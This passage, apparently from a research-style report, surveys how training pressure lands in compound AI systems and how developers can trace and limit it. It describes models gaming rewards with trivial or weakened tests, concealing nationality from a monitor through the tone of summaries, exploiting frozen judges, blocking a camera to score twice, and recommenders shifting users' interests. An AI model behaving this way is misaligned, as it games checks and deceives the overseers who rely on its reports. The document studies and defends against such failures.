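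Demski also mentions a disagreement with a correspondent, Ofer, who thought genetic algorithms were relevant to partial agency. Demski objected that the puzzle concerned systems that learn as they go, not a search among finished candidates. An experiment published the following year combined this kind of learning with a search among candidates.

### When an outer loop selects the learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by making its readers more predictable. Krueger et al. call the incentive for a behaviour hidden if the behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as if it wouldn't.

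#### A game against one's past self

Their clearest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action. These are its rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 a step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners to maximize only the current reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Cooperation would show that a supposedly short-sighted learner was giving up current reward for future reward.

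With ordinary training, the learners almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners at once, each in its own copy of the game. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

With large populations, the learners now often cooperated. A learner that happened to cooperate did better than the defectors, so the outer loop copied it. Larger populations were more likely to contain such a learner, and shorter intervals gave the loop more chances to spread it. The reward and each learner's training method had not changed.

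A second test used prediction instead of reward. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so predicting zero for both minimized the expected error on any single step. But predicting more than 0.5 for the first number removed the random variation in the second on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an expected total squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error of 1 on the second, for a total of about 1.25. Ordinary training did not learn to do this, which is consistent with Demski's argument. Population-based training with large populations often did.

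#### Why a short-sighted reward was not enough

The outer loop can favour cooperation because it compares learners over a longer period than their own training does. But cooperation also appeared when the loop ran after every step, so the longer period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also contributes. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to start from a better position, and the loop attributes that advantage to its current behaviour.

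Two experiments separated these causes. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop based on REINFORCE, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Most of its defections had followed other defections and earned −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves had followed cooperation and earned 0. This made defecting look no better than cooperating. A developer therefore can't guarantee short-sighted behaviour by setting the weight on future rewards to zero.

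#### A remedy that worked only in the simple tests

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment so that they don't benefit from their own earlier actions. If a cooperator and a defector swap places after every step, the cooperator always acts after a defection and earns −1, while the defector always acts after cooperation and earns 0.5. Without swapping, the cooperator would earn 0 and the defector −0.5. The swap reverses their ranking, so the outer loop now copies the defector.

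With context swapping, the results of both simple tests were close to those without an outer loop. The main exception was the game with only ten learners and selection after every step, where the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work in a simulated news service where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations visited less often. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 recommenders and selecting among them every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, selection was associated with less change than ordinary training.

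Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would change its users, it isn't evidence about how easily real readers change. The experiments do show that selection can exploit such an effect even when each learner's training doesn't account for it.

### Five places where a fault can sit

A compound system can have a fault in any of five places even when each component passes its own tests. The evidence is stronger for some of these places than for others.

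#### The orchestrator's choices

Testing the other components shows how they carry out instructions, but not which instructions they will receive or what their combined effect will be. Testing the orchestrator alone shows only its plans, and a plan to place ten orders of £900 looks reasonable unless the tester knows about the approval rule and adds up the orders.

In both AgentFlow and *E3-ORCH*, training changed how orchestrators divided up work. But these experiments measured accuracy and cost, not harm, so they support the mechanism in the purchasing example without showing that it leads to dangerous results.

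#### The interface

One component can send another a message that looks correct to a person but carries a hidden signal the receiver has learned to use. Checking that the sender's messages are accurate and that the receiver responds properly to clean examples won't reveal this signal, because it matters only when the two components work together.

Concept leakage is an observed case. Text can also mislead its recipient, as Liu, Yu and colleagues found when a trained model fooled its judges. Neither result shows how often language-model agents trained together would develop hidden signals in ordinary prose.

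#### A frozen specialist outside its tested range

If another component starts sending a frozen component unfamiliar inputs, repeating its original test won't reveal any rise in its error rate.

Gao and colleagues observed this problem with frozen reward models. The model that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would use to grade plans could have the same problem if the plans changed enough. The evidence for ordinary tools is less complete. AgentFlow's planner switched to a different search tool for medical questions, but the number of calls doesn't measure how often that tool made mistakes.

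#### The stored memory or scaffold

Developers usually test a model with an empty memory and a standard prompt. That test doesn't cover what the agent later stores in memory or any change in how the scaffold combines the model's answers.

Both kinds of fault appeared in the experiments on misevolution, one in a coding agent's stored strategies and the other in an automatically optimized workflow. Drexler suggested resetting a service to a saved state to limit what it retains. But an agent that remembers past work is often more useful, so developers facing the competition Gwern describes have a reason not to reset it.

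#### The outer selection process

In this case, the misalignment comes from the rule for selecting which versions of a system survive. A tester could examine every learner in Krueger and colleagues' game and find that its own training optimized only the current reward. The pressure to cooperate came from the outer loop, which compared the learners and copied the winners.

Their experiments produced this effect in small simulations. The case that it matters for commercial systems still rests mainly on argument. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on ratings of single replies, then each month keeps the version that brings the most users back. Training on single replies doesn't reward making people dependent on the chatbot, but the monthly selection does. Choosing among a few versions a month is much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the best fifth of a large population, so the effect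 could be small or take years to appear.

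## How can developers find where the pressure landed, and limit it?

When training raises a system's score, the score alone doesn't show which component produced the gain. Developers can investigate by mixing old and new versions of the components, or by replaying a single run with one thing changed.

### Swapping old and new weights

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. In a checkpoint swap, the developer takes each component's weights from before or after training and runs the system in every combination. Xu and colleagues did this for their market of agents that bid for turns. Each agent bids and acts with the same weights, so the mixed versions take their bids from one checkpoint and their actions from the other. These are the mean rewards in the crafting task over 32 game worlds:

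| | Actions from before training | Actions from after training |
|---|---|---|
| Bids from before training | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Bids from after training | 21.5 | 41.5 |

The total gain is 26.1 points, but the part due to bidding depends on the order of the swaps. Trained bidding adds 6.1 points if it comes first (21.5 − 15.4) and 14.3 if it comes after trained actions (41.5 − 27.2). The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over the possible orders:

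*bidding = (6.1 + 14.3) / 2 = 10.2*

*action = (11.8 + 20.0) / 2 = 15.9*

The two shares add up to 26.1 points, but they don't show the interaction between the changes. One change alone adds 6.1 points and the other alone adds 11.8, for a total of 17.9. The remaining 8.2 points appear only when the changes are combined, and the Shapley value splits them equally between the two.

These figures are imprecise because the four means have standard errors of 4.1 to 5.9 points. If the errors were independent, the interaction of 8.2 points would have a standard error of about 9.8, so it could easily be zero. Action's 5.7-point lead over bidding would have a standard error of 6.7. Only the total gain is large compared with its standard error, which is about 7.2. All four versions played the same worlds, so comparing them world by world might reduce these standard errors.

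A swap also can't show whether a frozen component has become less accurate, because the component's weights are the same before and after training and its share is therefore always zero. In the example with two tools and a frozen judge, the swap would attribute the whole rise in the pass rate to the planner and would not reveal the judge's growing error. To find that error, the developer needs a log of the judge's inputs. People can then grade the judge's verdicts on a sample of inputs from before training and another from after. The same log shows how often the system calls each component.

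Swapping in the trained planner raises the judge's pass rate by 10 points but lowers true accuracy by 5, so a developer learns much more by repeating the swap with a second measure than by using only the training reward. Mixed versions can also do badly just because their parts have never been used together. The number of combinations doubles with each added component, from four for two components to 1,024 for ten.

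### Tracing a single failure

A swap measures averages over many tasks. When a single run fails, developers want to know which component caused the failure and at which step. This is called failure attribution. Reading the logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to attribute failures.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects failures from 127 systems in a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark's logs include each agent's outputs but not its inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges that at least 21% of those failures can't be reliably traced from outputs alone, and introduces a second benchmark of 220 failures with complete inputs and outputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) revisits Who&When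 with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete logs, with the option of rerunning the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, short logs, best newer models | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long logs, best newer models | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The newer models are clearly better, but in long logs they still miss the decisive step more often than they find it. The percentages for long logs are consistent with a test of only 28 failures, where one more correct answer would add 3.6 percentage points. Providing complete logs is an easier way to improve accuracy. In the second benchmark, it raised step accuracy by 76% relative to logs with outputs only.

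Some of the remaining error may arise because the question has more than one reasonable answer. Suppose a search agent invents a fact, and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it. Who&When labels the earliest error that led to the failure, which is probably the search agent's. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. Before discussing the difficult cases, their expert annotators also agreed less about which step was at fault than about which component was.

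A model may contain more information about a failure than its answer reveals. Zheng and colleagues used labelled failures to train a simple classifier on the internal activations of a 7-billion-parameter model. In short logs, the classifier found the faulty step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of prompting the same model. Training without step labels can also help. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final judgment of a run, and this raised their accuracy at finding the first error in agent tasks by 2.5 to 5.4 points. The gains were larger in mathematics, where checking an answer usually means checking each step. An agent can also fail by omitting something, which leaves no wrong step to find.

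### Replaying the run

In counterfactual replay, the developer rewinds a run to the suspected step, edits that step, and replays the run from there. Credit assignment methods such as C3 also rewind the run, but they sample alternative steps instead. *DoVer* (2025) automates counterfactual replay by having a model propose the faulty step and an edit, then checking whether the edit improves the result.

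An improved result after a complete rerun is weak evidence that a change helped, because the system might have done better anyway. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 536 failures from three agent systems. Even with the model set to choose its most likely output each time, starting again from the beginning reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time. Three complete attempts, with or without criticism of the failed answer, repaired at most 6.9% of the failures, so most of the runs that changed had failed in a different way.

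The researchers' own tool records every model response and tool result. During a replay, it feeds these records back to the system up to a chosen step, then applies an edit and lets the system run live from there. Making one edit at a suspicious step repaired 20.15% of the failures. But replaying without an edit reproduced the failure only 81% of the time, so a developer needs to compare several edited replays with several unedited ones before concluding that the edit fixed the failure.

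Changing one message at a time can also miss the cause. Suppose two solvers send wrong numbers to a component that combines them. Sometimes correcting either number is enough to fix the result. But if both must be right, correcting only one changes nothing, and the test identifies neither solver as a cause. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) planted errors of both kinds in small test systems. Replacing single messages found none of the repairs that needed two. Their method also tried selected pairs and found every repair, with about half as many replays as testing all pairs. However, it was given correct replacement messages and a map of which messages influenced which. Hiding a tenth of the connections in that map cut the share of cases it solved completely from 100% to 55%.

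All of these methods start from a run known to have failed. But optimization pressure often lands in runs that score well, such as those where the judge accepts a wrong answer from the planner. To find these runs, developers also have to inspect a sample of high-scoring ones.

### Grading the steps

Intermediate supervision limits the pressure by grading what a component produces along the way. Reasoning researchers usually call it process supervision. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a partial form, in which only every second or tenth step has a label. Uesato and colleagues proposed step-level grading for language models in 2022, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a later paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with showing that it can improve mathematical reasoning.

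Grading each step in a compound system prevents a component from scoring well when another does its work. The main drawback is the grading itself. Human graders are expensive, and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a model trained to grade steps can be biased and open to exploitation, while a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to exploit. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step rewards can make training less stable and lead to needlessly long reasoning.

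Even when each step is graded accurately, a model can learn to do an early step badly if that raises its later rewards, because ordinary reinforcement learning includes those rewards when it credits the earlier step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) showed this in *MONA* with a model that writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model grades whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that valid tests earn 1 point and the code earns up to 1 more for the share of tests it passes. If the tests are demanding and the code passes 60% of them, the total is 1.6. If the tests are trivial and the code passes them all, the total is 2. In the experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests, and the measured reward was high, but the code did badly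 on a separate set of good tests.

### Narrowing what components can pass on

Developers can also limit the pressure by restricting what the interface can carry, as with the simple counter that only added up probabilities and the concepts rounded to 0 or 1. Ordinary prose restricts very little, as a second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows.

A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A frozen monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, but the monitor detected almost no mentions of it.

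The summaries now conveyed nationality through their tone. For a Welsh applicant, the summary described the balance of income and expenses as a low debt ratio, but for an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that the same figures left very little to spare. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's score fell sharply, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the concealment, because the model still hid nationality in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentioning it.

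How much information a message can hide depends on how many different versions would pass inspection. If two descriptions of the same income are both acceptable, the choice between them can carry one bit, which is enough to signal whether to accept or reject the application. Having ordinary code fill in a form from the application would remove the choice of wording, but it would leave out any useful information that has no field on the form. It also would not control which components the system calls.

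### Removing the reward for certain effects

If gradients pass directly from one component to another, developers can block them with a stop-gradient, which passes a value forward as usual but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The second component's errors then no longer train the first. This would keep a jointly trained concept predictor from learning to encode extra clues about the label in its outputs, but the second component could still use any clues already there.

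A stop-gradient makes no difference to a system like AgentFlow, where the planner adapts to the verifier only through the reward. To prevent this adaptation, developers have to change how they calculate the reward.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this. The designer first names a "delicate" part of the world, one that is easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to write a good reward, such as people's political beliefs. The program then scores each action as if that part had developed the way it would have under some default action:

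*score of action a = reward from a, with the delicate part as it would be under the default*

In the simplest example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream. Taking the long path earns 1 and taking the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can barge them into the river. Ordinary training favours barging and then taking the short path. With a path-specific objective, the program calculates rewards as if the person were still on the path. Barging then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to whether the path is actually clear.

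The researchers also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where selection among recommenders had made users' interests change faster. Scoring the recommenders as if they had not influenced those interests slowed the change, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. It didn't stop the change, since even random recommendations altered the simulated users' interests. The method removes the reward for causing an effect, so it is safe only if the effect is harmless when unrewarded.

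It also requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which developers can compute in a simulation but generally can't measure in the real world over more than one step. In a compound system, it would suit side effects such as changes to users or to long-term memory. It would suit a planner's instructions to its tools less well, because the planner's job is to influence those tools.

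### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues remove the later rewards altogether. Their method, MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its own reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. For the first of two steps, the difference is:

*ordinary credit = reward₁ + reward₂*

*MONA credit = reward₁ + approval₁*

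In the programming example, demanding and trivial tests both earn 1 point for validity, so the second step's reward no longer favours the trivial ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the trick.

Across ten training runs, the agent trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its code did better on the separate tests. In the loan task, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. In the third test, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, so an agent that plans far enough ahead can obstruct the camera and score twice. Agents learned this trick when trained with longer horizons, but not with a one-step horizon. When the researchers added noise to the approval,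 the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good results without the trick.

In one variation that failed, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision, instead of asking for a prediction. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which influenced the frozen copy. C3 and Optimas finish runs in much the same way, so they could also reinforce messages that exploit a frozen component.

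MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit in one step. In the programming task, the second step can still write the expected answers into the code. A step can also earn approval by misleading the overseer. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer wouldn't have foreseen, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. In January 2025 the researchers recommended against using MONA on the systems of the time because the risks were still limited.

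### Confining what training changes

Gradient routing controls where in the network a system learns something, while the limits discussed so far concern what it learns. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradient for each training example by a mask, so that the example updates only chosen weights. Developers can use this to train a separate set of weights on unwanted material and delete those weights after training.

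Researchers trained a network to play a small grid game, with one part for reaching diamonds and another for reaching ghosts. Only some of the games gave the training program a label showing which one the agent had reached. With labels for 5% of the squares, the diamond part did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. An agent trained with ordinary penalties learned to avoid ghosts when the label was visible and to seek nearby ones when it wasn't.

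*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a refined version of this method to remove biology knowledge from a language model trained on Wikipedia. At the same performance on other subjects, the model knew less biology than one trained on filtered articles, but general training took 6% more compute. Across models of 8 to 64 million parameters, larger models leaked less of the unwanted material into the remaining weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar mask to models made of many "experts", sending hazardous knowledge to experts that developers can remove.

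#### A monitor that doesn't affect the reward

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply the idea to cheating during reinforcement learning. They add two small sets of weights to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. If a monitor flags a run as cheating, that run updates only the set to be deleted. All other runs update both sets.

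The advantage over a penalty is easiest to see in one of their toy tasks. A model earns 1 point for saying what colour a banana is, plus 0.1 for padding the answer with a word like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". Penalizing flagged answers leaves "indeed" as the only padding that raises the score, so the model learns to use it. If the monitor is used only to choose which weights to update, both words earn the same bonus, so the reward doesn't favour "indeed".

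The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to return both a solution and the code that tests it, so it could cheat by weakening the test. The monitor could detect tests that accept every solution, but it could not detect other changes, such as the removal of a rule against reusing numbers.

| Training | What the model did afterwards |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged runs | Stopped using tests that pass everything, but removed the rule in about 26% of runs |
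| Extra weights deleted, but without routing | Cheated in about 22% of runs |
| Gradient routing, extra weights deleted | Almost never cheated |

The routed model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model when cheating was impossible. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the penalized model was honest.

It is less clear why deleting weights trained on one kind of cheating also prevents other kinds. In this experiment, the model may never have explored the hidden methods because the visible one already earned reward. That can't explain the results of a second experiment, because its 32-billion-parameter model learned from fixed examples of coding work. Half the examples contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered examples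 cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, the models trained with most methods rarely cheated, so the advantage of routing was unclear. Each method had only one training run.

Routing sometimes lowers performance on the real task, because useful skills can end up in the weights that developers delete. It can also fail if the model cheats in every run, leaving no honest work to reinforce. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, so language-model monitors may give different results.

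#### Separate weights for separate roles

When components share a model, the simplest version is to freeze the shared weights and give each role a small set of its own. In the earlier example of a web agent and a question answerer, training the first also made the second refuse less, because both scores included the weight *w*. If *w* is frozen, the web agent's own weight *u* has to reach 4 by itself to have the same effect on the web agent. The question answerer's score stays at 0, and it still refuses half the time. The drawback is that the roles no longer benefit from each other's training in the way that K2.5's text skills apparently benefited from its work with images.

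### Combining the limits

No single limit covers all three ways in which training can alter a component that nobody meant to train.

| Limit | Changed inputs | Changed use | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading each step | Partly closed | Closed only as far as the grades cover the choice of component | Open |
| Narrow interface | Partly closed | Open | Open |
| Stop-gradient | Blocks direct gradients, not the reward | Open | Open |
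| Path-specific objective | Removes the reward for effects the designer names | The same | Open |
| MONA | Removes the reward for setting up later steps | The same | Open |
| Separate weights for each role | Open | Open | Closed if the shared weights stay frozen |

Training a planner's own weights with MONA would address every column, though the planner could still change its tools' inputs in any way the overseer approved of. A developer can also undo the benefit by training ten planners with MONA and keeping the one with the highest total reward, because that choice again favours whatever raises the total, including tricks that span several steps. The developer has to apply the same limit when choosing between versions, as in the news simulation, which selected recommenders by their path-specific score.

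### What a test of the whole system adds

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language model: planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On HotpotQA, an 8-billion-parameter model with tools alone had an average F1 of 0.233 over ten repetitions. With all five additions, the average fell to 0.177. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all five.

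Planning had a negative Shapley value on both tasks, so on average it made the system worse. A reader could not have learned this from the planning instructions. On HotpotQA, a formula that adds a fixed amount for each added component explained 92% of the variation, which suggests that interactions were modest there. But Liu could calculate those amounts only by running complete systems.

A whole-system test gives little indication of where a fault lies, so developers still need component tests, logs and replays to locate it. The whole-system test also needs a measure that training didn't optimize. The model that wrote trivial tests scored very well on its own reward, and only the separate tests revealed the problem.

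Liu's results also depended on the central model. In a single run with the 8-billion-parameter model, adding self-reflection to tools lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.072. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the same addition raised it by 0.072. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the additions made almost no difference.
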